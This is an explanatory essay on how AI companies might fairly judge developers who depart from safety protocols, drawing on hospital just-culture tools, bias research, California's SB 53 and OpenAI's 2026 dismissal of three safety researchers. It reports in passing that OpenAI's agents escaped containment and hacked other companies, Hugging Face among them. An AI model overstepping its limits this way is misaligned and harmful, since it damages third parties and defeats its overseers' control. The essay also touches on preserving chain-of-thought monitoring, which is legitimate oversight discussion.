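# Deciding whether an AI developer who departs from a safety protocol should be held individually accountable

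## What counts as a departure, and where the four tests come from

AI companies write rules for how their staff test, contain and release models. When a researcher or engineer does not follow one of these rules, someone at the company has to decide whether that person deserves a penalty or whether the fault lies in the rule, the schedule, the managers or another company. Hospitals and airlines have made this kind of decision for decades, and the best-known methods come from them.

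Suppose a company requires every new model to complete a test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before the public can use it. An engineer releases a model when its test still has six hours left to run. Her manager can't decide what to do from those facts alone. The engineer may have clicked on the wrong model, misread the rule, or known the rule and ignored it, as everyone on her team does when a deadline is close.

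The engineer is a developer, meaning an individual who builds, tests or releases AI systems. The rule she did not follow is a safety protocol, which is a rule or agreed procedure that a company sets for building, testing, containing or releasing its models. The unfinished test is a pre-deployment evaluation. Her act is a departure from the protocol whether or not she knew the rule and whether or not anyone was harmed, so calling it a departure does not imply blame. A sanction, which does imply blame, is a measure the company takes against her as a penalty, from a written warning to dismissal or a report to the authorities. Coaching and retraining are not sanctions.

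Safety protocols cover several kinds of work, done by different people. Researchers on a safety team usually run the evaluations, sometimes with outside assessors. Engineers who maintain computers and networks handle containment, which means limiting what a model can reach during training or testing. Those limits failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over long periods) hacked into other companies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Senior managers normally read the evaluation results and decide whether to release the model. The engineer who then deploys it often did not run the evaluation or choose the release date.

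Rules on handling information apply to everybody. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this, according to KJZZ, and Balesni called the firing pretextual. The public facts do not settle who is right, but they show that an AI company has already dismissed people over alleged departures.

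### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Hospitals judge departures using methods based on the work of James Reason, a psychologist who studied how people contribute to accidents. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorted errors by what the person intended. An error is a slip or a lapse if the actions did not go as planned, and a mistake if they did but the plan was wrong.

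HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives pressing the wrong button as an example of a slip and forgetting a step in a procedure as an example of a lapse. The engineer slips if she means to send the model to an internal test server but picks the public server from the menu. She has a lapse if she plans to check the evaluation's progress, stops to answer an urgent call, and comes back believing she has already checked. Reason describes how interrupted people lose their place in a sequence and leave out a step. Slips and lapses happen to well-trained people doing familiar work, and HSE advises that training cannot eliminate them, though better design can make them rarer.

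An engineer who makes a mistake does what she meant to do. Suppose the protocol exempts small updates from the evaluation, and she sincerely but wrongly classes the new model as a small update. Reason would call this a rule-based mistake, because she misapplied a normally good rule. If nobody at the company has released a model of this kind before, and she wrongly judges that an older evaluation covers it, her mistake is knowledge-based.

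A manager can infer little about which of these happened from the amount of damage. Reason points out that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is amusing, but the same kind of slip at the controls of a nuclear plant can help cause a catastrophe. The cause of a terrible result may have been ordinary absent-mindedness, though managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume it must have been a huge blunder.

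Reason calls a deliberate departure a "violation", though he meant the word less harshly than it sounds. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book, he describes violations as usually deliberate but not malicious. The person intends to break the rule, but not to cause the harm that occasionally follows. He came to the subject through the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, where operators shut down one safety system after another so that engineers could finish testing an electrical device that was itself a safety measure.

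A routine violation is a shortcut that has become a habit. Reason compares it to the muddy track people wear across the grass when the paved path is less direct. Such shortcuts spread where the procedure is clumsy and nobody punishes breaking it or rewards following it. For example, an AI team might always release a model once its evaluation is 90% done, because the last 10% has never changed a result.

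Situational violations arise when following the rule would make the job impossible. British Rail's rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some couplings were so short that they could be fastened only at the moment when the wagons met and the buffers compressed, so shunters had to break the rule to join those wagons, and some died doing it. According to Reason, the problem arises because an organisation responds to each accident by forbidding whatever action contributed to it, which shrinks the range of permitted actions without reducing the range of actions the job needs. An AI company could create the same problem by requiring a pass from an evaluation that crashes on the new model's file format, while still holding the team to its release date.

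An exceptional violation happens in circumstances that the person has never faced, or has faced only in training. Reason describes two people inspecting an oil pipeline. One collapses from hydrogen sulphide fumes in the inspection pit, and his colleague jumps in after him, despite being trained to stay out and radio for help. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might find at night that the public model is disclosing customers' private messages, and replace it with a newer model whose evaluation has not finished.

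Some regulators extend the list to more blameworthy acts. In *Managing human reliability*, Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum adds the reckless violation, in which a person breaks a rule despite known dangers to themselves and others. In *Human factors*, Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, excludes sabotage from human error because saboteurs intend the damage they cause, and recommends disciplining them.

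Real departures do not always fit one category. HSE warns that observers often take mistakes for violations when the person was never properly trained in the procedure. The release log would look the same whether an engineer had ignored the evaluation rule or never heard of it. One kind of departure can also turn into another. A shunter or a developer who first breaks a rule because the job demands it may keep breaking it because the forbidden way is easier.

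### Just culture

Just culture is an approach that spares honest errors from punishment, since punishing them would achieve nothing, but does not spare recklessness or intent to harm, such as sabotage. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, described it as an atmosphere of trust in which people willingly give information about safety and also know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. He thought a "no-blame" culture was neither feasible nor desirable, because a blanket amnesty would go against natural justice and lose the respect of the workforce.

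His argument for leniency was largely practical. An organisation learns about its dangers from people who report their own errors, and people who expect punishment keep quiet. British Airways promised that it would not normally discipline staff who reported an incident, unless they had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have taken. The rate of reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. This is consistent with his argument but doesn't prove it, because the airline was also improving its reporting system in those years.

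A 1978 English ruling was much harsher. Lord Denning held, in an airline case, that some work demands so much skill, and failure in it has such serious consequences, that a single failure can justify dismissal. Reason rejected this as a "hang them all" judgement. Every pilot and control-room operator errs sooner or later, so an employer who applied Denning's rule consistently would have to dismiss them all.

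Specialists in system safety, the branch of engineering that treats accidents as products of a whole organisation, go further than Reason in the other direction. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) adopts the engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that operators' errors are products of their environment, so reducing error requires changing that environment. Dobbe is writing mainly about the people who operate and use AI systems, not those who build them. But a developer's environment can also lead to errors, for example if the release button works while an evaluation is still running.

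OpenAI used the language of just culture when it defended its three dismissals. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust. Few people would dispute the principle of forgiving good-faith mistakes but not serious breaches of trust. Managers still need a procedure for deciding which of the two a particular act is, because people disagree about that.

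### From a flow chart to four tests

Reason's 1997 chapter also includes a flow chart for grading the culpability of a single unsafe act. The manager first asks whether the person intended the action and, if so, its consequences. If both were intended, this suggests sabotage or something like it, which is probably a matter for the criminal law. The manager next asks whether the person was under the influence of alcohol or drugs, with some allowance for someone who was treating a medical condition. The manager then asks whether the person knowingly violated safe operating procedures, and whether those procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct.

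Reason's next question, which he took from Neil Johnston, is whether someone else from the same field, with comparable qualifications and experience, would have behaved any differently. If probably not, blame is inappropriate. The remaining questions concern gaps in training or selection and any history of unsafe acts. The answers place the act on a scale of diminishing culpability that runs from sabotage, through "possible reckless violation" and "possible negligent error", to blameless error. Reason thought that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts were blameless, but he based the figure on experience and cited no count.

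In the early 2000s the UK's National Patient Safety Agency adapted the chart for hospital managers and named it the Incident Decision Tree. Hospitals commonly responded to an incident by suspending the clinicians involved, Patient Safety Learning explains in a summary of the agency's work, although research traced most incidents to failures of the system. The agency wanted managers to ask whether suspension was essential. It grouped the questions into four tests:

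- the deliberate harm test, on whether the person meant to cause harm;
- the incapacity test, on whether ill health or substance abuse affected the person;
- the foresight test, on whether the person departed from a workable protocol in routine use and took an unacceptable risk;
- the substitution test, on whether a comparable colleague would have done the same.

Countess of Chester Hospital adopted the tree in November 2004, according to its *Guidelines for the Conduct of Formal Investigations*. Any manager dealing with staff involved in an incident could apply it, ideally as soon as possible after the event, and could work through it again if new information appeared. The hospital added two safeguards. The employee had to be told at the outset of the right to consult a staff representative, and a human resources adviser had to join at the start.

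In 2018 NHS England's *A just culture guide* replaced the tree. It kept the order of the tests, renamed the incapacity test the health test and made mitigating circumstances a separate final question. NHS England's *Being fair tool*, published on 9 May 2025, replaced the guide and rearranged the questions, as the table shows.

| Place in the order | 2018 guide | 2025 tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Deliberate harm.** Did the person intend to cause harm? | **Substitution.** Would peers with comparable experience and qualifications have acted the same way in similar circumstances? If not, or if unsure: did the person get the training that the peers got? Have the managers considered the person's background and experience? Was supervision in line with expected practice? |
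| 2 | **Health.** Are there signs of substance abuse, physical ill health or mental ill health? | **Foresight.** Do any agreed protocols or accepted practices apply? Are they workable, and do they reflect accepted practice? |
| 3 | **Foresight.** Do any agreed protocols or accepted practices apply? Were they workable and in routine use? Did the person knowingly depart from them? | **Deliberate harm.** Is there any suggestion of recklessness, wilful neglect or an intention to cause harm? |
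| 4 | **Substitution.** Would comparable peers behave the same way in similar circumstances? Did the person miss training that the peers received? Did senior colleagues fail to supervise as they normally should? | **Health.** Are there signs of substance use, or of physical or mental ill health that may have affected the person's actions? |
| 5 | **Mitigation.** Were there significant mitigating circumstances? | **Mitigation.** Were there significant mitigating circumstances? |

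Managers using the 2025 tool start by asking what colleagues would have done, rather than by looking for malice as in the older versions, and this change of order can alter the outcome of a case. NHS England says in the tool that the substitution and foresight tests are there to make sure managers have fully considered the wider system. If peers would have acted the same way, managers go back to reviewing the system. They continue with the individual only if they still suspect that the act was reckless, wilfully neglectful or malicious.

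The 2025 tool also widened the deliberate harm question, which in 2018 covered only an intention to cause harm, to include recklessness and wilful neglect. The foresight test no longer asks whether the person knowingly departed from the protocol. In 2018, an engineer who had never heard of the evaluation rule would have left the process at that question, with the advice that singling her out was unlikely to be appropriate. Under the 2025 tool, her protection would depend on other questions, chiefly those about training and supervision.

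The 2025 tool also has stricter conditions for use. Managers may use it only if the concern relates to a patient safety incident, a systems-based review of that incident has started or finished, and someone from the patient safety team and someone from the workforce team work through the tool together. Both versions include the statement that action singling out an individual is "rarely appropriate", and NHS England had already told managers not to use the 2018 guide routinely. The 2025 tool turns that caution into formal requirements. It also has managers begin with three questions from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker: who is hurt, what do they need, and whose responsibility is it to meet that need?

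These documents are guidance for managers, not law. Managers use them alongside their employer's own policies. If managers suspect that a crime contributed to a death or a life-changing injury, NHS England directs them to the police.

The tests were also written for clinicians, and parts of them fit an AI company badly. Several of the recommendations in the 2018 guide involve contacting a professional regulator, which software engineers generally don't have. The bigger difficulty is that the tools are designed for use after an incident. Reason assumed that the act under scrutiny had contributed to an accident or a near miss, and the 2025 tool starts from a patient safety incident. If the engineer releases her model six hours early and the evaluation then finds nothing wrong with it, she has departed from the protocol, but there may have been no incident. A company that borrows the tests has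 to decide for itself whether they apply to her.

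## Running a fair inquiry before anyone is judged

A manager can't apply any of the four tests to the engineer who released her model six hours early until he knows what she did, which rule covered her and what she believed at the time. The law often doesn't require him to find out. Most employees in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, work "at will", so a company may dismiss them without a hearing or a stated reason, as long as its real reason is lawful.

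Acas, the public body that helps settle employment disputes in Britain, lists the basic steps of a disciplinary process in its *Code of Practice on Disciplinary and Grievance Procedures* (2015): establish the facts, tell the employee of the allegation in writing, hold a meeting, decide, and offer an appeal. A tribunal can increase an employee's compensation by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably ignored the code. Acas wrote the code for ordinary workplace misconduct. An inquiry into a departure from a safety protocol needs a few more steps, because it runs alongside a technical investigation and the reviewers often know that somebody got hurt.

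### The steps in order

Someone first has to save the evidence, because much of it disappears by accident. Servers overwrite old logs, chat programs delete messages on a timer, and a colleague may repair the release tool the next morning, removing the confusing menu that led the engineer to pick the wrong server. The investigator should copy the evaluation's output, the release tool as it stood that night, the work rota, and the messages in which managers set the release date. An investigator who saves only the engineer's messages will find only her errors. Without any saved records, the inquiry depends on what people remember once they know the outcome.

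He then checks which version of the rule was in force that night, whether it bound release engineers or only the evaluation team, who could grant an exception, and whether anyone had told her about the rule. (The foresight test covers whether the rule was workable.) Companies tend to tighten their rules straight after an incident, so a manager who skips this step can easily judge her by wording that was added afterwards.

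The company also needs two investigations, run by different people. One team asks how an untested model could reach the public and how to prevent it, and the other asks whether the engineer deserves a sanction. Aviation has long separated the two. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation makes prevention the sole objective of accident investigations and calls for separate proceedings about blame. Both teams can see the logs and code, but the first team should not share what the engineer tells it in confidence. If a single team does both jobs, anything she says about the release tool could affect her future, so she has good reason to leave out embarrassing details that would explain the failure.

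This separation can't be complete. The safety team may find evidence of sabotage, so the company should announce in advance that it will pass on such evidence but nothing less serious. A promise of confidentiality also binds only the company's managers, so a court can still order the company to hand over its interview notes in a lawsuit.

An incident usually involves several acts. Suppose the engineer released the model early, silenced an alert an hour later because it resembled a false alarm from the day before, and told her manager the next morning that the evaluation had finished. The early release may have been a slip and the silenced alert an ordinary misjudgement, while the statement to her manager may have been a lie. Reason designed his flow chart for a single unsafe act, so managers should go through it three times, once for each act. If they judge all three together, the lie makes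 the slip look deliberate, and the company is left with a general charge of misconduct that she can neither admit nor rebut. Repeated departures can still matter, but managers can count them only after establishing each one.

The developer needs to see the allegations and the evidence early enough to prepare an answer, and she should be able to bring a colleague or adviser to the meeting. Without this, managers miss facts that only she has, such as that the release tool showed a green tick beside the unfinished test, or that a director had told her on the phone to go ahead. Acas also advises employers to have one person investigate and another decide, where practicable. This separation helps because someone who has spent two weeks assembling a case has usually formed a view of it.

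The company should give the developer its decision in writing, naming the act, the rule, the evidence and the reason for imposing a sanction or not. Without that document, she can't tell what to appeal against, her colleagues can't tell what the company forbids, and the next manager with a similar case has nothing to compare it with. A company may reasonably refuse to publish its reasons, since they concern one person's employment, but that doesn't justify withholding them from her.

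Finally, the developer should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision and has the power to reverse it. At a small AI company where the chief executive decided the case, this may have to be a board member or an outside arbitrator. Without an appeal, the decision would stand even if a colleague later returned from leave and confirmed the director's phone call.

If managers worry that a fair inquiry is too slow for a company that releases a model every few weeks, they can withdraw the engineer's release permission on the first morning. This protects the public without judging her. A full suspension is a more serious step, which is why the National Patient Safety Agency wanted hospital managers to ask whether it was essential.

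### What knowing the outcome does to reviewers

Most inquiries begin after something bad has happened, and knowing the outcome distorts judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because its result was bad. If thieves use the engineer's model to break into a hospital's network, hindsight bias will lead her manager to think she should have seen it coming. Outcome bias will lead him to think less of her decision even if he accepts that she couldn't have foreseen the attack.

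Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They described medical decisions and gambles to participants and asked them to rate the thinking behind each. In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision higher when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the patient had died. They knew everything the physician had known, including the odds, so the patient's death gave them no further information about whether the risk was worth taking. Outcomes affected participants' ratings even though, when asked, they said outcomes should not.

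Experts also judge the same care more harshly when the injury is worse, as Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney showed in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They took 21 real cases in which anaesthesia had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the study's purpose, whether the care had been appropriate. The severity of the injury significantly changed the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points.

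The anaesthesiologists were judging the kind of work they did themselves, and many still judged identical care to be careless when the patient was worse off afterwards. A company that relies on a panel of senior engineers may have the same problem.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested hindsight in a legal setting in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group of participants imagined they were at a planning hearing and decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Another group read parallel evidence as if at a trial, knowing that a flood had happened, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not paying. In the planning group, 24% wanted the precaution, while 57% of the trial group found the city negligent. Some of this gap may come from the difference between a hearing and a trial, but the trial group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been,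 as one would expect from hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group instructions that warned about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. This group's verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary trial group. A manager who opens a meeting by warning everyone about hindsight will probably change their judgments very little.

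Making reviewers write down alternatives seems to work better. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's history and asked how likely each of three diagnoses had been. Hindsight bias was less common, though still present, among those who already knew the correct diagnosis if they first had to give a reason why each of the three might have been right. An AI company could require each reviewer to write down one reason why a sensible engineer might have expected the last six hours of the evaluation to matter and one reason why she might not.

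The most reliable remedy is to have the panel judge the engineer's decision before learning the outcome. Someone outside the panel prepares a file that stops at the moment of release. However, everyone at the company may have heard about the hospital break-in, and even a reviewer who hasn't can guess from the panel's existence that the release went badly. The company can make guessing harder by mixing her file with files on early releases that did no harm. If it has no such files because it never looks into harmless departures, the panel has learned that the company enforces the rule only when harm follows.

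Withholding the outcome can also hide useful information. Investigators might learn from the break-in, for example, that the engineer had switched off a safeguard nobody had thought to check. So the people who collect the facts need to know what happened, and the outcome should be withheld only from those who grade the engineer's conduct. If it is too widely known to hide, the graders can at least write down what they would have decided if the evaluation had finished with a clean result, and then explain any difference from their actual judgment.

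### Telling discipline from retaliation

Even when reviewers are careful, a company can use their review to retaliate, that is, to punish someone for raising a concern or reporting a violation. The company will normally cite a rule that the person broke. A company with an honest case also cites a rule, so outsiders hear the same explanation either way.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

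A dismissal soon after a safety researcher raises a concern is weaker evidence of retaliation than it first appears, because raising concerns is the researcher's job and a dismissal in almost any month would closely follow one. When the inquiry began and what prompted it are more useful evidence. An inquiry suggests retaliation more strongly if investigators began with the critic and then looked for a violation than if they were following up a failed audit that happened to lead to the critic.

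Managers can check whether they are treating an engineer fairly by comparing her case with earlier ones. If four engineers released models prematurely last year and only the one who had complained to the board lost her job, the company has to explain what else distinguished her case. That explanation is hard to check if the company never recorded why it kept the other three.

Vague rules such as "Handle sensitive information responsibly" make retaliation easy, because almost everyone breaks them and managers can choose whose violations to pursue. Anthropic set a more definite rule in the autumn of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It told employees that they should share information with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, except for certain categories such as model architectures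 (the internal designs of its models). A rule like this lets employees know beforehand whether they would be breaking it.

If the engineer has accused the head of research of rushing evaluations, the head of research should not choose the investigator, decide the case or hear the appeal. Even if he would be fair, she and her colleagues cannot know that, and they will take his involvement into account the next time they consider speaking up.

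### Whistleblower protection in California and beyond

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects some employees of AI companies against retaliation. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

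The Act gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish a covered employee for disclosing certain information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act's transparency rules. Those rules require the largest companies to follow their published safety framework, so a report that managers are ignoring the framework can qualify for protection.

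The Act also makes retaliation easier to prove. Suppose a covered employee reports that her company is skipping evaluations its framework requires, and the company dismisses her a month later for misusing a database. She only has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case runs, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. The order can't stop the company from disciplining her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

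Companies with revenues above $500 million a year must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. Officers and directors receive the reports every quarter, but none of them receives a report that accuses them.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have considerable gaps. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* contrasts this with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person. It also notes that an employee who uses the anonymous channel in good faith, but without reasonable cause for her belief, has no claim under the same section if the company identifies her and punishes her. The state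 labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, while other violations of SB 53 can cost $1 million each. LawAI suggests that lawsuits by employees may deter large companies more than the fine does.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 do not cover contractors or outside evaluators, although AI companies often rely on them for safety testing. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. It is also unclear which employees are covered. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety probably are, but a court may have to decide. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal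 violations, including violations of SB 53, but not reports of dangers that break no law.

None of this protects someone who warns the public. Sayidali and colleagues recount how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and how OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from going to the authorities or their own managers. The ban doesn't cover contracts that stop them from going to journalists, the public or outside safety organisations.

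Attempts to go further have stalled. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect independent contractors, as well as current and former employees, who report dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

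*White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that a Utah bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. The article also describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI companies. California employees can now safely report violations of certain duties, and some of those duties could disappear if Congress passed the federal bill in that form. One of that bill's sponsors has proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

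### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Much of what the public knows about the preceding weeks comes from a Hindustan Times article that draws on interviews with the researchers and replies from the company.

Balesni and Korbak jointly led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the notes in which it works through a problem before answering. By the summer of 2026, people at several companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote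 a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt because of an inquiry by METR. OpenAI allowed this limited inquiry after its agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July, and it named Korbak to the team that worked with METR. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Korbak had also complained inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access.

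On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. The staff saw that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

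OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that their views on safety had nothing to do with their dismissal. In its statement of 9 October, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) quotes at length, the company said the alleged breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. It also said that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. KJZZ reported that OpenAI told NPR each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside evaluation group. The company has spoken of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but has not published the details.

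The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, and didn't specify what he had said or when. He said on X that talking to METR was his job. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason. Korbak calls this ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI replies that it had not approved Signal for this use and that Signal was not the sole reason.

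Wang's case seems to have little to do with Greenblatt. She says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem, but it has not publicly said what the problem was.

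If the researchers' account is accurate, OpenAI never explained in writing what any of them had mishandled, and it gave Korbak no specific allegation to answer. That would be a serious procedural flaw, and privacy would not excuse it, because the company could have given each of them a private letter. But it would not prove retaliation. A company can have a good reason to dismiss someone and still handle the dismissal badly, and OpenAI's lawyers may have advised managers to say as little as possible.

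The other evidence is mixed. The inquiry began with a leak to the press, which any company would investigate, and OpenAI had tolerated public criticism before. The newsletter thezvi quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. On the other hand, all three had been pressing the company on safety, two of them had helped investigate its worst incident, and the company had permitted at least some of their contact with outsiders. Their letter asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess the limits. The company says its policies were clear, and it could support that claim by publishing the ones it applied.

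Earlier cases offer little basis for comparison. In April 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi, he also says OpenAI told him explicitly which act it fired him for. If his account and Korbak's are both right, the company was more open with Aschenbrenner than with Korbak.

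The public record doesn't show whether any of the three passed on secrets, what OpenAI found beyond the events they have described, or whether the policies it applied were as clear as it says. It also doesn't show who made the decision, whether the researchers had criticized that person, or what happened to the other employees investigators interviewed. If some of those employees had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated them differently. The charge of retaliation would look weaker if OpenAI dismissed everyone who did so.

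SB 53 might help the three if their employment falls under California law, but mostly for what they said inside OpenAI. The Act does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood. Korbak's internal complaint about METR's access and Balesni's talks with senior people might qualify if their concerns involved a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. If either man could then show that his concerns had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its reasons in court.

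On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the three researchers regard the terms as a retreat from the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. The assessors can't read the company's internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

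These terms give staff at least part of the clear rule that the researchers' letter requested, but an employee who wants to warn Apollo about her own managers now knows that the company will hear of it. On the same day, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a company spokesperson's reply that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

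## Testing for deliberate harm and for incapacity

Once the manager has established what the engineer did, he can ask whether she meant to cause harm and whether she was unfit to work that night. Usually neither is true. If either is, the case needs a different process from an ordinary departure.

### Intending the act, the breach and the harm

The deliberate harm test in the Incident Decision Tree kept Reason's two opening questions, which ask whether the person intended the action and whether they intended the harm. According to the Alexandria Patient Safety Alliance's *The Incident Decision Tree*, a guide to the tool with worked examples, the first question is about the action or omission, not its result. A nurse who decides not to give a drug intends the omission, unlike one who forgets. She may still have had a good reason, so the manager has to ask separately whether she intended to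 harm the patient.

One of the guide's exercises describes a typical violation, deliberate but not malicious, by a nurse caring for a dying patient in severe pain. She told the sister in charge that a doctor had approved diamorphine, a strong opioid, over the phone, but she had never called him. She lied about this at first, then admitted it and said that doctors were impossible to get hold of. She knew she was breaking the protocol, had given drugs without a prescription before, and did not regret it.

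The nurse intended the act and the breach, and she lied to cover up the breach, but she seems to have wanted to relieve the patient's pain. An engineer at an AI company would be in a similar position if, to get an urgent fix to waiting customers, she told a colleague that the safety team had approved the release by phone when she had never called them. Her lie would be serious, but it wouldn't be evidence that she wanted to hurt anyone.

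### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal lawyers make finer distinctions between wanting harm and failing to prevent it. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, sets out four states of mind. The table applies them to AI companies.

| State of mind | Attitude to the harm | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
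| Purpose | The person wants to cause it. | An engineer secretly disables a model's safeguards so that it will injure the company's customers. | Messages describing the plan, or changes that serve no engineering purpose |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that it will happen, whether or not they want it. | A researcher changes a failed evaluation result to a pass, knowing that executives will rely on the false record. | The original result, and proof that she had read it before changing it |
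| Recklessness | The person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. | An engineer releases a model after reading a warning that it will help users break into hospital networks. | The warning, and a reply in which she dismisses it |
| Negligence | The person fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. | An engineer overlooks the step on her checklist that would have told her the evaluation was still running. | A clear checklist and good training, with no sign that she was aware of the risk |

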